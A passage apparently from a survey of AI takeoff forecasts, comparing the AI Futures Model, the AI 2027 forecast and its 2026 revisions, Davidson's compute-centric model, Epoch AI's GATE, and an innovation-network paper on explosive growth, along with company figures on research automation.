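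He also raised the disputed upper bound on improvement beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This increased the chance of more than ten years of progress in one year from about 15% to about 25%, but hardly changed the chance of more than three years. The objection about limits therefore undermines the forecasts of extreme acceleration much more than the forecast of threefold acceleration.

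The threefold forecast depends heavily on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for that is mainly researchers' guesses about working conditions they have never experienced. If ASARA only doubled the pace of software progress, the median run would produce about one year of progress in its first year, no more than AI was already making each year.

Another reader questioned whether any number of ordinary researchers could match one who is far more capable. Davidson replied that he estimates how many extra copies a slightly more capable researcher is worth, then applies the same exchange rate at every higher level. The model also assumes that adding copies never stops helping, which is unrealistic for literal copies but may be reasonable when the copies stand in for greater ability. He hopes the two simplifications roughly cancel. The model counts data as part of software. AI researchers would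 have to create new training material themselves, and Davidson called the lack of careful thought about this one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

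## The AI Futures Model, from automated coding to superintelligence

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI has already replaced human researchers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also model the years leading up to that point. They made their first takeoff forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

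*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides takeoff into the periods between four milestones. A superhuman coder matches a company's best coder but works 30 times as fast, and 5% of the company's chips can run 30 copies of it for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human at every cognitive task.

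For each gap, they estimated how long people would need to cross it with no help from AI and no additional chips. They then divided that time by the factor by which AI speeds up software progress.

| Milestone | Speed-up from AI | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
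| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, for example, would take people 19 years. It would take nine months at 25 times human speed and less than one month at 250 times. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times as AI improves. If it rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, this step takes about 3.6 months, close to the four months between the median dates. In total, the forecast has AI doing 118 years of human research in 13 months.

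Most of these numbers are judgements. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, since people would still have to choose experiments and wait for results. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which would make the first gap zero. Their 80% range for how long humans alone would take to close the last gap ran from 2.4 years to a million years. As a result, their range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

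Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a company that worked on the project's timelines, gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first gap, compared with 0.3 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two groups disagreed more about when takeoff would start. FutureSearch (2025) had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters expected. The scenario was also faster than most of its authors thought likely. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast case.

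The blogger titotal criticised the companion model of when superhuman coders would arrive, and the project published a response, according to Scene Wiki's *AI Futures Project*. The team later found serious mistakes in that model and described them in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. It also left out computing power for experiments, and a programming error overstated the speed-up from AI systems between today's and the superhuman coder.

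With Lifland's median parameters, fixing these problems and revising other inputs moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that early automation has a weaker effect. Including experiment compute in the model, projecting slower growth in chips and staff, and updating other parameters each added about a year. The modelling corrections changed the team's views more than anything it had observed in AI since April.

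The takeoff forecast also had a weakness. To estimate some of the longer gaps, Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how quickly research gets harder, and they inferred this from their own guess about the first gap. They used r values of 2.77 and 1.56, both well above the 1.2 that Davidson and Houlden chose. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they wrote that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, because the evidence is too thin to extrapolate conclusively.

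### Three stages, two skills

The December 2025 replacement covers the whole path in one model, and it lets the supply of chips grow. It uses these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best human researcher's taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
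| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

The first two milestones are easier to reach than those of the same name in *AI 2027*, because they no longer require 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. The last two concern general ability, but the model simulates only AI research, so it converts research skill into general ability by a method the team calls very rough.

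AI research needs two skills in this model. Coding turns ideas into working experiments, and research taste determines which experiments the company runs and how much it learns from them. The model combines them as follows:

research effort = experiments completed × value of each experiment

The model calculates the number of experiments from coding labour and computing power, using the kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu use, so a shortage of chips for experiments limits what extra coding can achieve. As in Kwa's model, the share of coding that AI can do rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve, and people do the rest. Once coding costs almost nothing, the company can speed up further only by buying chips or choosing better experiments.

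Research effort then improves software much as in the basic growth equation. Better software and more chips in turn improve the AI's coding and research taste.

The same equations apply throughout, but a different part of the loop matters most in each stage. Before the Automated Coder, the main question is how soon AI can do all the coding. Between the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher, progress depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is and how quickly it improves. After that, people contribute nothing, and AI either keeps accelerating its own progress or is limited by the supply of chips.

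### Measuring taste in standard deviations

The model measures AI's taste against that of the researchers at a leading AI company. It places the best researcher about three standard deviations above the median, a level that roughly one person in 740 reaches in a normal distribution. Lifland's central estimate in December 2025 was that an experiment chosen by the best researcher is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies an experiment's value by the cube root of 3.7, or about 1.55.

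A superintelligent AI researcher is six standard deviations above the best human, and so nine above the median. By the same rule, its experiments are worth about 50 times (3.7³) as much as the median researcher's. No human researcher is nine standard deviations above the median, so data on people can't show whether the rule still holds there. The rule could also be wrong within the human range, because a few outstanding researchers who set a company's direction may matter far more than their own experiments suggest.

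Taste can drive an explosion even when extra coding no longer helps, because better experiments need no additional chips. The team calls this a taste-only singularity. To test for it, they hold coding and chips constant after full automation and ask whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. The ratio of one doubling time to the last is:

b = 2^(d/m − 1)

Here d describes how quickly research gets harder as software improves, and m describes how quickly AI's taste raises the value of its experiments. The ratio m/d plays the same role as r in the basic growth equation, so b is below 1 when m is larger than d.

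With Lifland's median parameters, d is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each doubling then takes about 20% longer than the last, so taste alone doesn't sustain an explosion. In *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the last. The new model matches or exceeds that pace in 17% of simulations, and in 38% each doubling is at least somewhat shorter than the last (b is below 1). Fast takeoffs are more common when AI advances early. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below the old forecast's median. This is partly because the team assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at taste.

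Superintelligence is still possible when b is above 1, because companies keep buying chips and better coding still helps a little. In some simulations, the step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration fades and AI needs much more computing power to reach superintelligence.

### Evidence and guesswork

The team says that only some of the parameters rest on data. The past growth of time horizons comes from METR's measurements. To estimate how fast research taste improves, the team looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of other measures. This is real evidence, but research taste may improve faster or more slowly than the skills in the comparison. The team guessed the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs and the extent to which longer horizons get easier to reach.

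Each forecaster chooses his own parameters, runs the model and then adjusts the results for whatever he thinks it misses. Lifland's forecasts in December 2025 were:

| | Model output | After his adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median date | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated Coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years | 43% | 60% |

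He moved the dates later mainly because the model may contain mistakes and doesn't represent shortages of data. He made his takeoff forecast faster because AI might also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI researchers might switch to work that needs fewer experiments. Much of the 60% therefore comes from processes that the model doesn't simulate. The adjustment is small for takeoffs under a year, since new factories would take time to have an effect.

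Kokotajlo shifted his takeoff forecast in the same direction. He called the AI Futures Model the best available model of AI research automation, but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. He expected little evidence on takeoff within the next year. He also thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact value of any parameter.

### One assumption worth two decades

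The most damaging criticism of the December model is that one of its 33 parameters, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could by itself move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the current horizon is five hours and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 125 working years, roughly Lifland's estimate. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is between 15 and 16 doublings away. If every doubling takes five months, the Automated Coder arrives in about six and a half years. It arrives in under three and a half years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and in about 14 years if each takes 10% longer. A few years of data aren't enough to distinguish these cases reliably, especially when companies have recently changed how they train models.

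The AI Futures Project argues for faster-than-exponential growth on theoretical grounds. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, which an exponential curve never does. This supports an upward bend at some point but gives little indication of when it starts. When Kokotajlo assumed purely exponential growth instead, his own forecast moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster growth in horizons since 2024, even the exponential curve reached an Automated Coder in 2030.

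The endpoint was just as hard to define. Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, while Lifland thought it would need one many times longer. Both figures were guesses about tasks far longer than any METR had timed people doing.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's first update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still based its forecasts on time horizons. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland, using the same equations, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time because METR had improved its measurements and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo lowered his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to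 one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the *AI 2027* scenario's measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff it describes would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, after more data had come in. So far, this comparison can test only the scenario's account of the run-up to takeoff, not the takeoff itself.

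In August, the AI Futures Project added two anchors that don't depend on time horizons. One is AI company revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the team prefers, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of this anchor assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially.

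Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, or 4.25 doublings, which takes about 21 months. Changing his inputs gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
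| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The last two rows use the range from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. Even the lowest value delays the Automated Coder by only about two years. The uplift anchor therefore largely resolves the complaint that one obscure parameter controls the date, and it uses three inputs instead of 33. Its endpoint is also clearer, since an uplift of 20 has a more definite meaning than a horizon of a century. But uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. The evidence that uplift is growing came largely from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, whose average estimate went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the growth slows before AI can do the hardest coding tasks, the exponential will give a date that is too early.

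All three anchors gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters for the full model.

None of this helps much with takeoff after the Automated Coder, which depends on research taste and experiment compute. The August version made two changes to that part of the model, with opposite effects. One adds the time the leading company needs to train each new model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, went further and gave a 25% chance that unmodelled delays would prevent any takeoff shorter than six months.

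The other change concerned taste. After seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves by about 10%. He also raised his estimate of the value of the best researcher's experiments from 3.7 to 4 times the median researcher's. If everything else kept its December value, these two changes would lower b from 1.21 to about 1.07. With Kokotajlo's estimates, in which taste improves faster still, b would fall to about 0.9. Modest differences of opinion about taste can therefore determine whether the loop fades or accelerates.

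### The surprise of November 2026

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The update estimated that actual progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

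All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
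| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The simpler extrapolations deserve more weight here than the full model. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate means relying on a small, unusual minority of runs. This works well if the model has the right structure and its parameters were merely too cautious. If the structure is wrong, those runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and then predict later progress incorrectly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed prediction but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold effect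 in May, the predicted date moved later. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most of them extrapolate from a single company's records, which cover a short period.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but less far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI labour explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, because the company had good reason to give its more productive researchers extra chips for experiments. Doubling experiment compute from its usual level could have made progress about 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. A smaller contribution from AI would bring the evidence closer to what the August model predicted.

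In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the evidence for an earlier date of full automation strong, but the evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderate. AI research labour has grown faster than he expected as models improved, and a twofold acceleration without a bottleneck contradicts the most pessimistic views about computing power. But chips for experiments could still become the limit later, when AI labour is far more plentiful. In the AI Futures Model, progress at that stage has to come from research taste rather than coding, and November's figures provide little information about that stage.

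The step from superhuman researcher to top-expert-dominating AI is even less certain. Tadepalli argues that people with long timelines mostly doubt this step, because AI may lack the data to master fields other than AI research. METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they give these sceptics no reason to change their minds. The forecast of 35% to 65% for 2027 depends on both the speed of research at Anthropic and the model's rough conversion from research skill to general ability.

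## Models that include chips and the wider economy

The AI Futures Model doesn't simulate AI automating chip design, chip production or the wider economy. Other models do, which adds two feedback loops to the software loop. In the hardware loop, AI helps design better chips and make more of them, and the extra computing power trains and runs better AI. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

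These loops matter most if software can't sustain an acceleration by itself. Estimates of r for software lie on both sides of the threshold of 1, while Eth and Davidson's figures for computing hardware were 5 to 7, which would stay above 1 even after a large correction. Even with high returns, the hardware loop can be slow because each round of improvement has to go through factories.

### Why chips respond more slowly than code

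A new algorithm improves every chip a company already owns, but a new chip design improves only the chips it buys from then on. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model built by Epoch AI, expresses the difference in one equation:

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of S) − δC + I × H × S

C is effective compute, S is software efficiency, and δ is the fraction of computing power lost each year as chips fail or become obsolete. I is the quantity of new chips bought, measured in dollars at normal prices, and H is the computation each dollar buys. Software growth multiplies the whole stock, C, while better hardware raises H, which affects only the last term.

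Suppose a company owns 100 units of computing power, loses 30 units a year and buys 50, so that it has 120 after a year. If its software doubles in efficiency, those 120 units do the work of 240. If chip designers instead double the computation per dollar, the year's purchases supply 100 units and the company ends up with 170, only 42% more than 120. A 30% annual loss is realistic, according to *GATE*, so a company must keep buying chips to maintain the computing power it has.

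Making more chips takes longer still. *GATE* cites estimates of 1.6 to 2.2 years between starting to build a chip factory and producing chips. Rushing also costs more, because suppliers of specialised equipment can't expand quickly. The model represents this with a cost that rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. If the exponent is 3 and the equation's other cost parameter is 1 (values chosen here for illustration), adding 100% of the existing stock of chips per year costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and adding 300% costs seven times the normal price.

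The economic loop is also limited because cognitive labour can't replace bricks, machines and land. In the model from Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. Further growth would require more equipment or better ways to use it.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

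Davidson's 2023 study for Open Philanthropy simulates all three loops together. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation builds on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which estimates the computation needed to train human-level AI by comparison with the human brain. It also builds on economists' work on automation, including the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

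Davidson treats AI capability as a matter of effective compute in the largest training run, which is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

His main takeoff interval runs from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, weighted by value. At 20%, AI could already add about $10 trillion a year to world output. That is a fifth of what went to workers, which was about half of the roughly $100 trillion in world output.

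His best guess was that crossing this interval takes 10,000 times more effective compute, but the evidence for it was weak. He considered how AI performance changes with model size and how animal behaviour changes with brain size, and thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

The time needed then depends on how quickly the three quantities grow. Davidson first made a rough calculation that assumes AI does not speed up this growth. Effective compute initially grows about fivefold a year, partly because developers use a rising share of the world's AI chips for their largest training runs. Going from 1% of those chips to all of them would supply a 100-fold increase, half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Once developers use all the chips, the share cannot rise further, and growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year. At the average rate of about threefold a year, crossing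 the gap takes eight years.

The full simulation adds bottlenecks that lengthen this to 12 years, and then AI labour, which shortens it to five. AI gradually takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. It therefore improves algorithms and chips, and it also enlarges the economy that pays for training. Varying the inputs gave this distribution of takeoff times, in years from 20% to 100% automation:

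| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, AI research | Davidson's judgement, whole economy | Davidson's judgement, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

"AI research" here covers both software and hardware. Its automation takes longer to go from 20% to 100% because many of the simulations assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work. It therefore tends to reach 20% earlier, when AI is still too weak to speed up progress much.

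The shortest takeoffs occur when human-level AI turns out to be easy to train, which keeps the gap small. Developers would also still be using only a small fraction of the world's chips for any one training run, so they could cross most of the gap by spending more, without waiting for better chips or algorithms.

Chips bought to train an AI can later run many copies of it as workers. In one of Davidson's examples, a company trains human-level AI over four months, then uses a tenth of the same computing power to run about 100 million AI researchers. They could double software efficiency in about a month, even if doing so had become 100 times harder than it was for human researchers in the early 2020s. This is the main reason Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of human-level AI. The calculation counts only labour, so it leaves out any delay from a shortage of chips for experiments.

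Davidson also examined how takeoff would appear in economic statistics by comparing each doubling time of world output with the next. If output doubles in 24 years and then in eight, the ratio is 3. Every ratio since 1913 has been below 2, and the four doublings before that had ratios between 2 and 3. He expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, but put the chance of at least one above 8 at more than 20%. Christiano's test classes a takeoff as slow if a four-year doubling of output finishes before the first one-year doubling. With ratios that high, the economy could have a fast takeoff by this test even if AI improved gradually.

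### How the forecast date moved

The simulation's median date for human-level AI was 2043, and the central scenario in the interactive version reached full automation around 2040. Both dates soon looked late, because the inputs had grown much faster than Davidson assumed. In the interactive model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. By early 2025, Epoch AI's data showed the compute used in the largest training runs growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, a combined rate of about 12-fold.

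The starting point also needed revision. Suppose that AI could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. With Davidson's estimate of a million-fold gap between 1% and 100% automation, full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 operations of effective compute, not the 10^36 in the original model. The two changes affect the central scenario as follows:

| Change to the model | Full automation |
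|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for full automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Scenarios that varied these assumptions and let spending slow as training became more expensive gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. The 2026 date required the most aggressive assumptions, and AI has not automated the whole economy. The move to 2034 is based on measured trends, but the rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, a judgement drawn from a few tests of AI research skills.

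The central scenario has done better so far. In it, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is similar, although it measures the research work that AI completed at one company, not what AI could do.

Faster growth in inputs makes the takeoff shorter as well as earlier. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes ten years to grow 10,000-fold. At 12-fold a year it takes 3.7 years, even if AI contributes nothing to research. A takeoff of about three years, Davidson's median, would therefore no longer require much of a feedback loop, if his estimate of the gap is right and the growth continues.

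The model's results are less credible near full automation. In the updated central scenario, computation per dollar improves about 10,000-fold in the two years around that point. Building one new chip factory takes about two years, and the new chips would still have to replace the old ones. The model omits such delays, so its hardware loop runs much faster than it could with anything like present manufacturing.

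Davidson had also expected investors to begin a surge of spending around 2034. Although investment is one of the three quantities that determine how quickly AI crosses the gap, his model assumes that the surge happens and that spending grows faster afterward. It doesn't derive the surge from what investors stand to gain.

### GATE and the decision to invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) makes investment depend on its expected rewards. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, where "endogenous" means that the model works out investment and technical progress for itself instead of taking them as inputs. It has three modules, each of which feeds the next:

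- The AI development module converts spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute.
- The automation module converts effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can do and a number of "digital workers" to do them.
- The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people, equipment and natural resources to produce output. Some of the output goes back into AI, which closes the loop.

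In the automation module, AI automates a fixed initial share of tasks until effective compute reaches a threshold, and each tenfold increase after that automates an equal additional share. If the initial share were 20% and full automation required 10,000 times the threshold compute, each tenfold increase would automate another 20% of all tasks.

Computing power has two uses in the *GATE* model, training AI and running it. Training produces a more capable AI that its owner can copy any number of times, but each copy uses computing power whenever it runs. The two uses can partly replace each other, because an AI that spends longer on a problem can often solve a harder one. Under one setting, using 100 times more computation to run an AI extends what it can do as much as ten times more training would. This works only within limits, so a hard enough task still needs a larger training run.

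A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker used by economists, makes all the decisions for the whole world, choosing investments to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides the chips between training and use. In the standard version the planner knows how AI will develop, so it invests heavily long before AI earns much.

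The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the work for Epoch AI, describes the main mechanism as a change in the nature of labour. Investment can increase the number of machines in a few years, but not the number of people. Once AI does people's work, investment can increase labour too.

Epoch AI found that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. In its model, economic growth during the period of automation was 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could have enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

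Much of this growth comes before full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, a common definition of "explosive", requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. These results surprised them because tasks in the model are hard to substitute for one another. The model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, the same as Tadepalli's central value for AI research.

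They then tried to lower the model's predicted growth by adding three assumptions. AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors were unsure how much work AI could ever automate, and workers who lost their jobs to AI could not move to other tasks. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, which is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth became explosive around full automation.

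The investment figures are harder to believe. Optimal AI spending for 2025 in the standard version was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all of that work, reaching that point even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous sum. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest plans of the time, was a $500 billion commitment. Adding uncertainty and benefits that investors don't capture to the model lowered initial spending from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

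Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight, because real companies compete, borrow and face regulators, and none collects the gains of the whole world. The model's planner also already knows that enough computation will automate every task, so it doesn't face the main risk that makes investors hesitate.

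Potlogea and Ho also call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the model's outputs show what would follow from a set of assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. They are more useful for seeing how the parts of the economy interact than for predicting amounts or dates. Some settings also produce errors because the computer fails to find the planner's best choice, so Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the input slightly and check whether the result jumps.

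GATE is particularly unsuitable for questions about superintelligence because training has value in the model only when it lets AI take over more human tasks. Spending on training therefore drops to zero after full automation, even though a more capable AI might do things that people never could.

The other feature is that software research in GATE depends on spending, with no separate term for AI researchers. Software can therefore improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if research spending also grows enormously, and Potlogea and Ho calculate that this would require the economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, can't happen in GATE. The lack of such an explosion in GATE's results is therefore not evidence against one in reality.

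GATE also assumes that AI can replace people at every task without robots, even physical work, and it omits shortages of training data. Including these limits would slow its predicted growth. Growth would be faster if the model let AI improve other technology, such as batteries and medicine, which it holds constant. In a later report, Epoch AI calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of, but says that realistic predictions would need further work to fit the model to real-world data.

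### When sectors speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, covers part of what GATE leaves out. It models the economy as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

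Automation strengthens two kinds of feedback in this network. In the technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in others, which in turn speeds up research in the first. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. The condition for explosive growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, is:

strength of technological loops + strength of economic loops > diminishing returns to research

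The strength of a feedback loop depends on how the sectors of the economy connect, as a simplified two-sector example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% through extra AI labour, but slows it by 1% because ideas get harder to find. The software loop therefore falls 0.2 percentage points short of sustaining itself, and on its own it fades. The hardware loop also falls short by 0.2 points.

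Now connect them. Let each 1% improvement in chips speed up software research by 0.5%, and each 1% improvement in software speed up hardware research by 0.1%. If software improves by 2.2% while chips improve by 1%, the changes in the two growth rates are:

software: (−0.2 × 2.2) + (0.5 × 1) = +0.06%

hardware: (0.1 × 2.2) − (0.2 × 1) = +0.02%

Both sectors speed up, although neither could alone. Two such sectors accelerate together when the product of the links between them exceeds the product of their shortfalls. Here the product of the links is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the product of the shortfalls is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

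If the link from software to hardware were half as strong, the product of the links would be 0.025 and growth would slow down. Growth could still accelerate again through the economic loop. If the extra output funded enough research to reduce each shortfall from 0.2 to 0.15, the product of the shortfalls would be 0.0225, below 0.025.

An r below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion once AI can also improve chips and enlarge the economy, but the explosion would depend on those slower feedback loops. In this example, software can't accelerate for long unless chips keep improving too.

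### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years.

"Singularity" here means the date at which the model's equations give an infinite value, not the arrival of superintelligence or people losing control of AI. No real economy will become infinite, since continuous equations give that result only by allowing rounds of research to become infinitely short. The date is best read as a limit on how long the equations could describe the world.

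The path to that date is informative, however. In the simplest equation with a singularity, in which the growth rate rises as a fixed power of technology, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. If the singularity is six years away, growth changes like this:

| Time remaining | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 1 |
| 3 years | 2 |
| 1 year | 6 |
| 3 months | 24 |
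| 1 month | 72 |

The growth rate has only doubled by the halfway point to the singularity. Most of the acceleration comes in the last year, which is less time than it takes to build a chip factory. Unless production had become much faster by then, actual growth would fall below what the equation predicts before reaching the most extreme stage. The simulation is therefore better evidence that growth could become several times faster within six years than that it could become a hundred times faster.

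Tasks that are hard to automate pose a more basic problem. If people permanently had to do even 1% of software research, Amdahl's law implies that the acceleration would eventually plateau, so the simulation's assumption of full automation is essential.

The effect of automating 5% of research in other sectors also depends on how easily tasks can replace one another. Under Amdahl's law, it could make a sector's research at most 1.05 times as fast, however good the AI became. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the limit is 1.11. With an elasticity of exactly 1 there is no limit, but a millionfold increase in AI labour would still only double the speed. Of these three cases, a fixed 5% can keep a feedback loop going only in the last.

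Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough, which is a demanding condition. In the basic growth equation, if the share of tasks left to people halves every year, the ceiling on research speed rises exponentially, and technology eventually does too, at a fast but steady rate. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving must take less time than the last, which can happen if better technology itself drives automation.

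This is uncertain, particularly outside software. An AI can test a new algorithm on chips that already exist, but chip production and much other research involve physical work. Automating that work takes robots and equipment, which the economy has to build first.

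## Measuring automation and acceleration inside AI companies

The least certain inputs to takeoff models describe what happens inside a few companies. They include how much of the research AI does, how much faster people work with it, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies split research budgets between people and chips. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on several of these in 2026, but few of them correspond directly to a takeoff model's parameters.

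### What the companies count

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Lines of code merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| Anthropic | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision |
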